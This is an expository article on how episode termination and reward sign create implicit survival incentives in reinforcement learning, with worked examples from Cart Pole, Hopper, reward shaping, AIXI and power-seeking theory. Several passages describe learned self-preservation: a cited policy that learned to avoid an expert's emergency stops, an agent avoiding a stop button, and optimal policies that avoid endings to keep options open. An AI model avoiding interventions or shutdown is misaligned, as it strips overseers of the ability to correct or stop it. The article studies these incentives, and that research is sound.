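# Implicit survival incentives created by episode termination in reinforcement learning

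## What an episode is and what the agent loses when it ends

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a numerical reward. In many problems the agent works in episodes, each of which runs from a start state to an end, after which the agent returns to a start state to begin another. Reward stops when the episode ends. If the agent could have expected more positive reward by continuing, it loses that reward when the episode ends early, so training will favour actions that delay the end. A survival incentive is any advantage that longer episodes have over shorter ones under the training objective. It is implicit when it results from an ordinary reward and an ordinary rule for ending episodes, and nobody meant to give the agent a reason to last.

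### Balancing a pole

The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a common beginner's exercise, simulates a cart on a frictionless track with a pole attached upright by a loose hinge. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of the situation. Here the state is four numbers giving the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent then takes an action, either pushing the cart left or pushing it right, and collects a reward of +1. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on the state, and training changes this policy. The episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track.

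Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount for delay. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

In the pole task every r is 1. An episode of T steps therefore has a return of T when γ = 1, and of (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) when γ is smaller. The Farama Foundation also offers an older, optional reward scheme that gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends the episode. The table gives the return under both schemes for a run of 10 steps and a run of 200, each ending in a fall.

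| Steps until the fall | +1 per step, γ = 1 | +1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −1 at the fall, γ = 1 | −1 at the fall, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.56 | −1 | −0.91 |
| 200 | 200 | 86.60 | −1 | −0.14 |

With +1 per step, the longer run earns a much higher return at either discount factor. Yet the reward doesn't penalize falling, since the agent collects its +1 even on the step that topples the pole. The reward function is a constant 1, so nobody could tell from it alone that the task involves balance. Only the rule for ending the episode contains that information. If the designers had let the pole fall and ended the run whenever the cart crossed to the left of centre, the same reward would have trained an agent to keep right.

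The older scheme includes the fall in the reward. Without discounting, every run that ends in a fall scores −1, no matter when the fall happens, so the agent can improve its score only by not falling at all. With γ = 0.99, a later fall scores better because the discount shrinks a penalty that is further in the future. Two reward schemes for the same task can thus give an agent different reasons to keep the pole up.

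The discount factor also sets how much a longer episode is worth. At γ = 0.99, a run that never ended would have a return of 100, and extending a run from 200 steps to 500 adds only about 12.7, compared with 300 without discounting. At γ = 0, the return from any state is 1 whatever happens next, so there is no survival incentive. Murphy interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. If some outside event stopped the pole task after each step with a 1 in 100 chance, the agent would reach the reward k steps ahead with probability 0.99^k (ignoring falls), which is the weight that discounting gives that reward. Discounting therefore acts like a random ending that the agent can't influence, whereas the agent can act to avoid a fall.

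### The price of an ending

An agent can learn to keep a pole from falling by comparing sums of rewards, without any concept of a pole or of an episode's end. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the simplest learning algorithms. The agent runs its current policy for a number of episodes. For each step, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed and subtracts a baseline, which can be the average over the sampled runs. It then makes actions followed by above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the pole leans to the right and the rewards from there average 20 points. A push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, and 40 points follow. A push to the left speeds the fall, and only 3 points follow. The algorithm scores the pushes at +20 and −17 and shifts the policy toward pushing right.

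Many algorithms start learning before the episode ends. They estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. Since G_t = r_t + γ·G_{t+1}, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A learner can therefore use the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards it has not yet seen, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose one push leads to a well-balanced position with a value of 80, while the other topples the pole and ends the episode. The reward is 1 either way, so with γ = 0.99 the good push is worth 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2 and the bad one is worth 1. The agent therefore loses 79.2 in later reward when the episode ends.

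The bad push is worth exactly 1 because it leads to a terminal state, which ends the episode, and the learning rule counts no reward after that. Equivalently, Murphy treats a terminal state as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, that gives zero reward. A ten-step run then gives ten rewards of 1 followed by endless zeros, instead of stopping after the tenth reward. The sum is the same at any discount factor γ, because γ^k × 0 is 0 for every k. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses absorbing states so that one notation covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Programmers often prefer a function that gives each state a probability of ending the episode, which *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) notes is also mathematically equivalent.

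The equivalence shows that ending an episode is an outcome with its own reward, which is zero at every later step. A designer who writes a rule for ending episodes also sets that reward, possibly without noticing. Kostrikov and colleagues note that many imitation learning algorithms assign the zero implicitly. In the pole task, zero forever is the worst possible outcome because every other state gives a reward of 1. In a task with different rewards it might be the best, so adding the same constant to every reward can change what an agent learns when episodes can end.

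An episode is truncated when something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts it off before the task has ended. The current version of Cart Pole, for example, stops any run that reaches 500 steps (an earlier version stopped at 200), even if the pole is still upright. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the software library that includes Cart Pole, distinguishes truncation, which depends on elapsed time, from termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached. A learning rule can treat the two differently by counting future rewards as zero after a termination and using an estimate of the last state's value after a truncation.

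So far, the agent has gathered its own experience, which is called online learning. It acts with its latest policy, sees how long the pole stays up, and uses the result to improve the policy. In offline learning, the agent must find a good policy from recorded data, such as a log of someone else's attempts at balancing. Levine and colleagues stress that this dataset never changes during training, so an offline learner can't test an action it is unsure about to find out whether the pole falls.

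### Incentive, tendency and goal

A reinforcement learning agent is trained on an objective that contains only reward, not life or death. Yet an agent that repeatedly catches a leaning pole can seem to want to stay alive, and the field's vocabulary encourages this interpretation. Murphy writes of the number of steps that an agent "expects to live", and Kostrikov and colleagues of rewards that encourage agents to "survive longer". The question is what this apparent wish to live amounts to, given that reward alone can produce it.

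The designers of the pole task intended to reward survival. Their +1 is a survival bonus, a positive constant that a designer gives the agent for each step on which it has not failed, and the Farama Foundation says the aim is to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. Other cases are less deliberate. Kostrikov and colleagues studied agents that learn a task from an expert's demonstrations, and they noticed that a reward function which is always positive "implicitly provides a survival bonus", though nobody had added one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to avoid an expert's emergency stops simply because each stop ended the episode, although the researchers had attached no reward or penalty to the stops.

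Three different claims hide in the sentence "the agent wants to survive", and they need different evidence.

One is about an incentive in the training objective. This incentive depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the rule for ending episodes, so anyone can work it out on paper before an agent exists, as the table above does for the pole. An untrained agent that acts randomly faces the full incentive but still drops the pole.

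A trained policy has a learned tendency to survive if, across a range of situations, it usually does what prolongs the episode. Finding this out requires running the policy. Such a tendency usually follows from an incentive, but it can arise without one. A program that merely copied a skilled human's pushes would keep the pole balanced without ever having received a reward. Some offline learners also keep to the situations in their recorded data over long stretches, which researchers call a "survival instinct". This comes from the low value those methods put on unfamiliar actions, so it would need a separate explanation even if the behaviour looked the same as that produced by an incentive to prolong the episode.

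The last and most demanding claim is that the agent represents its own survival as a goal. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximizing return and for particular accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon. In the first sense, every reinforcement learner has a goal by definition, and for the pole agent at γ = 1, maximizing return is numerically the same as maximizing episode length. The claim is then true but rather empty. This usage also blurs whose goal is in question. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer, who has a purpose in mind, such as keeping the pole up, from the agent, which receives a learning signal meant to reflect that purpose.

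In psychology's stricter usage, a goal is a cognitive representation, and an organism counts as pursuing a goal only if it has such a representation. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts this usage to machines by defining a goal as a compact encoding of what the agent is to achieve, paired with a function that measures progress toward it. The pole task doesn't require such a pair. A policy can balance the pole well by computing a weighted sum of the four numbers in the state, then pushing right when the sum is positive and left when it is negative. That formula does not seem to contain a goal of survival.

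Many agents, however, have a value estimate as well as a policy, and in the undiscounted pole task the value of a state is the expected number of steps left, so such an agent does contain a number that tracks how long it will last. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) makes the related point that learners with no model of their environment do not explicitly plan more than a step ahead, but they plan implicitly because expected reward carries back information about how desirable later states are. The value estimate is probably better described as representing return than survival. The two coincide here because every step gives the same reward. If the designers rewarded something else, training would make the same estimate predict that instead, whether or not it went with a long episode.

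A bare tendency and a represented goal both keep the pole up, so behaviour in the familiar task can't distinguish them. They should lead to different behaviour when the agent meets a new kind of ending. Suppose the agent trained without a button on the track, and now there is one that stops the episode when the cart rolls over it. If the agent has only the tendency, it has no reason to avoid the button until shortened runs have changed its policy. If it represents staying in the episode as a goal, and has some way of predicting what the button does, it should avoid the button the first time.

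## How the sign of the reward decides whether an agent avoids the end

If every step of the pole task gave a reward of −1 instead of +1, the best policy would be to drop the pole as fast as possible. The two versions differ only by a constant of 2 per step, and the exact effect of such a constant can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Adding a constant to every step

Take an episode of T steps with rewards r_0 to r_{T−1}, and add a constant c to each of them. The terminal state still pays zero. The new return is

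G′ = (r_0 + c) + γ(r_1 + c) + … + γ^{T−1}(r_{T−1} + c) = G + c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

The fraction is the return of a T-step run in the pole task. It counts the steps of the episode but gives later steps less weight, so "discounted length" is a convenient name for it. T usually varies from run to run even under a single policy, so the policy's expected return changes by

c · E[(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)]

which is simply c·E[T] when γ = 1.

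Adding a constant c to the reward at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every policy gains the same amount. This happens when every episode lasts exactly 500 steps, when no episode ever ends (each policy then gains c/(1 − γ)), or when episodes stop at random with a probability that the agent can't influence. Otherwise the constant favours some policies over others. Let J be a policy's expected return before the constant is added, and L its expected discounted length. If policy B has a higher L than policy A but a lower J, B overtakes A once c exceeds (J_A − J_B)/(L_B − L_A). So for any two policies that differ in L, some constant reverses their order.

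Raising the constant never shortens the best policy's episodes. Suppose A is best with a constant c_1 and B is best with a larger constant c_2. Then J_A + c_1·L_A is at least J_B + c_1·L_B, and J_B + c_2·L_B is at least J_A + c_2·L_A. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves (c_2 − c_1)(L_B − L_A) ≥ 0. Since c_2 > c_1, L_B is at least L_A.

Discounted length isn't quite the same as average length. One policy might always last 50 steps, while another lasts either 1 step or 99 with equal probability. Both average 50 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the steady policy has a discounted length of 39.5 and the erratic one only 32.0, so a positive constant favours the steady policy.

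Adding a constant to every reward can change whether an agent avoids ending the episode, because the constant shifts the rewards within the episode but not the zero in the terminal state. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't have this effect, because the zero stays zero and the other rewards keep their signs.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, trained a simulated aircraft with a reward function inferred from comparisons between pairs of flights. Raising the scores of both flights equally doesn't change which one is preferred, so the comparisons don't determine the constant, and Bewley and colleagues had to choose it themselves. In the landing task, an early end usually meant success, so they made all the rewards negative to discourage the aircraft from prolonging the flight. Their other two tasks, which involved following and chasing another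 aircraft, had a fixed length. There they used positive rewards, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

### A goal, a crash and endless wandering

Suppose an agent has three options. It can walk to a goal 30 steps away, where it receives a reward of +5 and the episode ends. It can crash immediately, which gives a reward of −5 and also ends the episode. Or it can wander forever. Each step of walking or wandering gives the same reward r, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

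The goal's reward arrives after 30 steps, so it is worth 5 × 0.99^30, or about 3.70, at the start. The per-step reward r adds about 26.0r over the walk, so going to the goal returns about 3.70 + 26.0r. The crash returns −5 whatever r is, and wandering returns r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r.

| Step reward | Walk to the goal | Crash at once | Wander for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −9.3 | −5 | −50 | crash |
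| −0.1 | 1.1 | −5 | −10 | goal |
| 0 | 3.7 | −5 | 0 | goal |
| +0.1 | 6.3 | −5 | 10 | wander |

The environment and the rewards for reaching the goal and for crashing are the same in every row. The best policy is to crash when the step reward is below about −0.33, to reach the goal when it is between that value and +0.05, and to wander when it is above +0.05. A designer who picks −0.5 to make the agent hurry gets an agent that crashes on purpose, because crashing, though meant as a punishment, gives the highest return at that step reward.

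Even at −0.1 per step, the agent avoids the crash only because it can reach the goal. Without a goal, crashing gives a higher return (−5) than wandering (−10). Crashing is also better when the goal is 110 or more steps away, because of the penalties the agent would accumulate on the way.

With a step reward of +0.03, the best policy still walks to the goal and ends the episode, even though every step earns a positive reward. This is because reaching the goal returns about 4.5, while wandering returns only 3.

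### What an ending has to pay

The threshold of +0.05 in the example follows from a general rule. Suppose an agent can finish now for a terminal reward G, or go on collecting r per step for ever. Going on is worth r + γr + γ²r + …, which is r/(1 − γ). The agent does better to finish only if

G > r/(1 − γ)

The agent might also wait for n steps and finish then. That is worth

(1 − γ^n) · r/(1 − γ) + γ^n · G

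which is a weighted average of going on for ever and finishing now. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers that go into it, so waiting never beats both. The same formula gives the value of a goal that is n steps away, which is why the distance to the goal has no bearing on whether walking to it beats wandering. In the example the rule is 5 > 100r, or r < 0.05, at any distance.

The discount factor also matters under this rule. With r = 0.1, the terminal reward must exceed 10 at γ = 0.99, and 100 at γ = 0.999, for ending the episode to be the better choice. An agent that can end the episode for a terminal reward of 20 should therefore do so at γ = 0.99 but continue at γ = 0.999, even though the rewards are the same. Without discounting, r/(1 − γ) has no finite value, and if the agent can continue forever at any positive step reward, no finite terminal reward is enough to make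 it stop.

An agent has reason to avoid the end of an episode when continuing has a higher value than ending, and in general the sign of the next reward doesn't determine which value is higher. Researchers often use the shorthand that positive rewards encourage long episodes and negative rewards encourage short ones. This shorthand is exact in the tasks for which Müller and Kudenko (2025) use it in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, where every step, including the one that ends the episode, gives the same non-zero reward.

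Suppose each of the next ten steps gives a reward of +1 and each later step gives −1. At γ = 0.99, staying forever gives a discounted return of about −81. If the agent can only leave now, it should leave, even though the next reward is positive. If it can leave at any time without penalty, it should stay for ten steps, for a discounted return of about 9.6, and then leave. The value of continuing therefore depends on both the rewards and the exits available later.

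A terminal reward can also cancel a survival incentive completely. In the pole task at γ = 0.99, where the agent gets +1 for each step, suppose it also receives a terminal reward of 100 one step after the pole falls. A run of T steps then returns 100 × (1 − 0.99^T) from the steps and 100 × 0.99^T from the terminal reward. The total is 100 for every T, so the agent has no incentive to delay the fall. With a terminal reward of 101, the best policy is to drop the pole immediately.

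Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, chose their terminal rewards by this kind of calculation. Their agent helps to optimise a design, such as the position of an antenna, and decides at each step whether to run a slow simulation or use a fast approximation. Each simulation gives a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0. With these rewards alone, an agent that never ran a simulation would get the best possible return, zero, even if it never found a good design. Bakker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any episode that runs out of time or simulations before the design reaches its target. If the budget is 50 simulations and the agent has used l of them, the penalty is −(50 − l) − 1. Every failed episode then scores −51, while the worst successful one scores −50, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early to avoid running simulations.

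Some designers want a survival incentive and choose the step reward to create one, as is common in robot control. In other systems, a learned model determines the sign of the reward, and nobody has compared that reward with the value of ending the episode.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A reward that arrives only at a distant goal gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. They often want to do this without changing which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes how early attempts went wrong. If the agent received a positive reward in some area and no penalty for leaving, it gained more reward by going back there again and again.

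Ng, Harada and Russell found a way round this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a state of higher potential and loses that gain when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F preserves the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling all the rewards, may change it in some task.

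The reason is visible in the sum of the extra rewards over an episode of N steps:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Φ(s_0) depends only on where the agent starts. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, γ^N·Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero, and shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, correcting a common misreading, that an agent walking in a circle can still collect positive shaping rewards on some or even all of its steps, but can't raise its total return by circling. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto add that shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s) under every policy, so it preserves near-optimal policies too. This is useful in practice because training rarely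 finds the exact optimum.

When episodes end, however, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) remains, and the agent's actions affect both the final state and the number of steps N. If every terminal state has the same positive potential, the term is larger for shorter episodes, so shaping adds an incentive to finish early. If that shared potential is negative, the agent instead has an added incentive to prolong the episode.

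Grześ illustrates the problem with an agent choosing between two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should pick the second. With shaping, however, moving to the first state is worth 1000γ and moving to the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly every discount factor in use is far higher.

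Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s_0) for every policy, because the last one cancels any gain or loss from earlier changes in potential. A state where one episode ends can keep its normal potential in another episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but he found that this only moves the problem back one step, since the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the original proof covered only tasks that never end or that have a single absorbing state, while Grześ's treatment extends to episodes that end in different states and at different times.

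Müller and Kudenko connect this result with the constant from the start of the section. If every state has the same potential, c/(γ − 1), the shaping reward on every ordinary step is (γ − 1)·c/(γ − 1) = c, so adding a constant is a special case of shaping. If the terminal potential is zero, the reward on the last step is c/(1 − γ) instead of c. In the pole task, with c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent gets a reward of 100 for falling, the same correction that cancelled the survival incentive above. A designer who adds c to every step, including the last, leaves the terminal potential at c/(γ − 1), which can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, missed the requirement that the terminal potential be zero.

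The correction can bias exploration early in training. Müller and Kudenko looked at how shaping affects the first updates, when the agent's value estimates are still at their initial values. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, the estimates start at 0 and γ = 0.99. If a designer shifts the potentials to make ordinary steps neutral, each of those steps gains 1, and the correct final step gains 100. An agent that reaches some ending early in training receives this large reward and may return to that ending before it has found a better one. With a step reward of +1, the signs are reversed, and the agent at first avoids every ending, including the goal. The best policy is unchanged in both cases, so these are exploration biases that enough training should remove. Müller and Kudenko consider the method less suitable where episodes are short or where it is very important which ending the agent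 reaches.

### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) derives the same dependence on the reward range for AIXI, a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it calculates expected reward across a vast class of possible environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions and updating the weights with experience. No computer can run AIXI, but it is defined exactly enough to prove theorems about its behaviour.

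At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The environments it considers assign a probability to each possible percept, and for technical reasons these probabilities may add up to less than 1. (Some programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can tell in advance which ones will.) A set of probabilities with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If an environment ν gives one percept a probability of 0.6 and the only other a probability of 0.3, there is a 0.1 chance that no percept arrives. In symbols, with h for the history so far and a for the action, the probability of death is

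L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

The interpretation is reasonable because AIXI's policy takes a history ending in a percept and returns the next action. Without a percept, the policy has no input, so the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues' first main result is that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a terminal state. Any environment with missing probability can be converted into a second one that assigns the missing probability to a special death percept, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The death percept has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it arrives. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the second adds only terms that contain a reward of zero. An agent whose probabilities sum to less than 1 therefore behaves as if death had a reward of exactly zero, even though no one specified that reward. They conclude that an agent needs no explicit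 representation of death to take it into account effectively.

They then consider AIμ, an otherwise identical agent that knows its true environment μ. An action that leads to certain death at the next step has a value of 0. If rewards can't be negative and some other action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so AIμ avoids the deadly action. If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep it alive has a value below zero, so AIμ takes the deadly one. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and shifting them to the range [−1, 0] makes it the best. Martin and colleagues describe this shift as turning the agent suicidal, but they state the theorem for strictly negative rewards. The difference matters a little, because an agent that could live on at a reward of exactly 0 per step would have no reason to prefer death.

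Both theorems are about certain and immediate death, so they don't imply that an agent with positive rewards avoids risking death. Suppose that, at γ = 0.99, a safe path gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever, while a leap has a 10 percent chance of killing the agent and otherwise leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The safe path has an expected return of 10 and the leap has one of 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the agent should leap.

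Martin and colleagues found the dependence on the reward range surprising, because adding a constant to the rewards normally makes no difference in their field, where environments usually have probabilities that sum to one and the interaction never stops. It matters here for the same reason as in episodic learning, because the constant shifts every reward except the zero at the end. They suggest that designers might use this dependence as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself as soon as it became capable enough, without anyone having to specify or enforce a condition for this. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

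AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate its risk of dying, and its estimate falls steadily as it survives. Suppose it initially considers two environments equally likely. In one, each step has a 10 percent chance of killing it. The other is identical except that nothing ever kills it. Each time AIXI survives a step, the odds in favour of the risky environment fall by a tenth, because survival was certain in the safe environment and only 90 percent likely in the risky one. After 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the risky environment is only about 11 percent. Only its own death could raise the odds again, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk was.

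AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but it may still believe that actions it doesn't take would kill it. In one example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience is equally consistent with the jump being deadly or harmless.

Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave like theirs. AIμ knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy without training, whereas a real agent might never discover an exit, even if taking it would maximise its reward. AIXI's growing optimism also seems to depend on its having only one life. An ordinary training algorithm continues after an episode ends, so it can learn from runs in which the pole fell as well as those in which it stayed up.

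### Endings that close off options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, give a different reason why an agent might avoid an ending. They treat the terminal state as an absorbing state whose reward can be high or low, like any other state's. They also ask what the best policy does under most of the possible reward functions for the same environment.

A simplified version of the argument uses eleven states. The agent can end now, or go on and later settle permanently in any one of ten other states. It optimizes for the long run, so only the reward of the state where it settles matters. If the rewards of all eleven states are drawn at random from the same continuous distribution, ending now is best only when the terminal state draws the highest reward, which has probability 1 in 11. For most draws, the agent goes on because ending would rule out the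 ten alternatives.

The sign of the reward makes no difference here. If all eleven rewards are negative, the probability is still 1 in 11. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either, because the terminal state receives the constant too.

If the terminal reward is fixed at zero, the sign of the other rewards matters again. Ending is never best if the ten other rewards are all positive, and always best if they are all negative, however many alternatives the agent gives up. If each reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, ending is best only when all ten are negative, which happens 1 time in 1,024. The argument from reward sign and the argument from the number of alternatives can thus support each other or conflict.

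The two arguments also apply to different situations. The comparison between continuing and ending concerns one agent with one reward function, and anyone who knows the numbers can calculate it. The options argument describes what is typical across reward functions, so it helps mainly when the reward function is unknown. It carries less weight when somebody chose the reward function deliberately, perhaps to make finishing attractive. It does not explain the agent's behavior in the pole task, because every step gives the same reward wherever the cart is and keeping options open has no value in itself.

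## Survival bonuses and early termination as design tools in robot control

In robot control, designers usually want long episodes, because a walking robot that falls over can't keep walking. They therefore create survival incentives on purpose, by rewarding the agent for every time step it stays upright, ending the episode as soon as something goes wrong, or doing both.

### The Hopper reward

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with four body parts and three hinges, and researchers often use it to compare learning algorithms. At each step the agent applies a torque between −1 and 1 at each hinge. With the default settings of the Farama Foundation's version, the reward is

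r = 1 + v − 0.001 · (a_1² + a_2² + a_3²)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and the a's are the torques. The agent receives the 1 only while the robot is "healthy", which requires three conditions. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a reimplementation of the task, gives the limits:

- The torso is higher than 0.7 (it starts at about 1.25).
- The torso leans no more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, from upright.
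- The other numbers that describe the robot's state lie between −100 and 100.

The episode terminates when any condition fails. Otherwise the Farama Foundation's version truncates it after 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated time.

The torque penalty is at most 0.003 per step, so a hopper that stands still for the whole run scores close to 1,000. One that hops at 2 metres per second without falling scores about 3,000, a third of which comes from the constant per-step bonus. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this bonus a "survival incentive", and *WestWorld* (2026), which uses the same reward to plan a robot's movements, calls it a "survival bonus".

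### Before the robot can walk

The forward speed term already gives a skilled hopper a reason to stay up, since falling ends the episode and forfeits the reward for further progress. An untrained hopper has little such reward to lose. Without the constant survival bonus, a hopper that only balances earns slightly less than zero because of the torque penalty, so falling over would be marginally better. The bonus makes balancing worth learning before the agent has learned to move forward.

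A larger constant isn't always better. The table compares four made-up behaviours at γ = 0.99, ignoring the torque penalty. Each moving hopper travels at 1 metre per second.

| Behaviour | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge forward, fall after 50 steps | 39.5 | 79.0 | 237 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Hop shakily, fall after 100 steps | 63.4 | 126.8 | 380 |
| Hop for ever | 100 | 200 | 600 |

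The bonus changes which early attempts look like improvements, but hopping forever is still the best policy in every column. With no bonus, lunging beats standing, and the agent has no reason to practise balance for its own sake. With a bonus of 1, standing beats lunging and a shaky hop beats standing, so the agent can improve in stages. With a bonus of 5, an agent that has learned to stand would get a lower return from trying a shaky hop. A hop at this speed must last at least 69 steps to beat standing when the bonus is 1, and at least 179 when it is 5.

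In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the same three bonuses on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that estimates the values of actions and adjusts the policy toward the better ones, and averaged the results over ten runs. They left the bonus out of the test scores to compare the policies fairly. The default bonus of 1 did much better than either alternative. With a bonus of 0, the agent struggled to find a basic gait and tended to end up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never stepped forward, because the bonus outweighed the other terms in the reward.

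This is direct evidence that the size of a survival incentive can change what an agent learns, but the test covered only three values, one robot and one algorithm. Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms and more realistic robots may behave differently.

In another experiment, Reda and colleagues found that training got stuck at standing more often when the policy chose target angles for the joints, which a simple feedback controller then tried to reach, instead of choosing the torques directly. Standing became easy because one fixed set of angles could hold the robot upright, and the problem was most severe on Walker2D. Without changing the bonus, they addressed it by first training the agent from a wider variety of starting poses, then returning to the usual near-identical start once it had a basic gait.

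*Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022) reports a similar outcome on a Hopper with a reward of about 1 per step, where the agent seemed to settle on doing nothing until the time limit.

Mania, Guy and Recht had run into the problem in 2018 with simple random search, which makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves toward the changes that scored better over whole episodes. Reda and colleagues cite their work as evidence that a survival bonus can trap certain types of algorithm in a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that every small change makes worse. The trap is deeper for a method that adds up rewards without discounting. Over a 1,000-step run with a bonus of 1, standing scores 1,000 and the shaky hop in the table scores 200. The hop would have to last more than 500 steps to outscore standing. Mania and colleagues subtracted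 the bonus during training, whereas Reda and colleagues found that TD3 needed the bonus, so whether it helps depends on how the algorithm searches as well as on the reward.

### Ending the episode on a fall

If the ordinary rewards are positive, an engineer can create a survival incentive without a bonus by ending the episode when the robot fails. *DeepMimic* (Peng et al., 2018) did this when training simulated characters to copy recorded human movements such as backflips. The reward measured how closely the character matched the recording. If a part such as the torso or head touched the ground, the episode ended and the character received no reward for the rest of the recording.

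When Peng and colleagues removed early termination, a character could fall over and keep miming the movement on the ground. It still earned some reward because it matched some of the recorded joint angles. Ending the episode when the character fell reduced the value of lying there to zero.

Early termination also changed the training data. Without it, an agent early in training spends most of each episode on the ground, so most of its data is of little use for learning a backflip. Ending the episode at a fall lets the agent try again. The comparison shows that early termination works, but it doesn't separate this benefit from the effect of the lost reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the survival incentive.

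Some designers let the episode continue after the robot falls. The DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated tasks, has a Hopper whose reward is always between 0 and 1. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) notes that this robot gets 0 when it topples over, but the episode continues. The agent therefore still has a reason to stay up, but a fallen hopper can earn reward again if it gets back up. In the Farama Foundation's version, a fall ends the episode, so the hopper can earn no more reward. *Can we hop in general?* found that neither the performance of algorithms nor conclusions about their usefulness carried over between the two Hoppers. The robots' bodies and rewards also differ, so the termination rule can't fully explain this result.

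### Turning limits into endings

A robot also has to stay within limits that have little to do with falling, such as a maximum torque on a joint. One common approach adds up the violations and requires the total to stay below a threshold. This suits a resource like fuel, but exceeding a torque limit can strain a joint no matter how long the robot stayed under the limit beforehand.

*CaT: Constraints as Terminations for Legged Locomotion Reinforcement Learning*, by Chane-Sane and colleagues (2024), treats a violation as a possible end to the agent's future reward. A worse violation carries a higher probability of ending it, up to a maximum that the designer sets for each limit. If δ is that probability, an action that would otherwise be worth r + γV, where V is the value of the next state, is worth

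(1 − δ) · (r + γV)

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained policies this way for Solo, a real four-legged robot, and reported that it crossed difficult obstacles while keeping closely to its limits.

The method needs positive rewards for the reason derived in the last section. If r + γV is −100 and δ is 0.1, breaking the rule raises the value to −90, so the agent has an incentive to break it.

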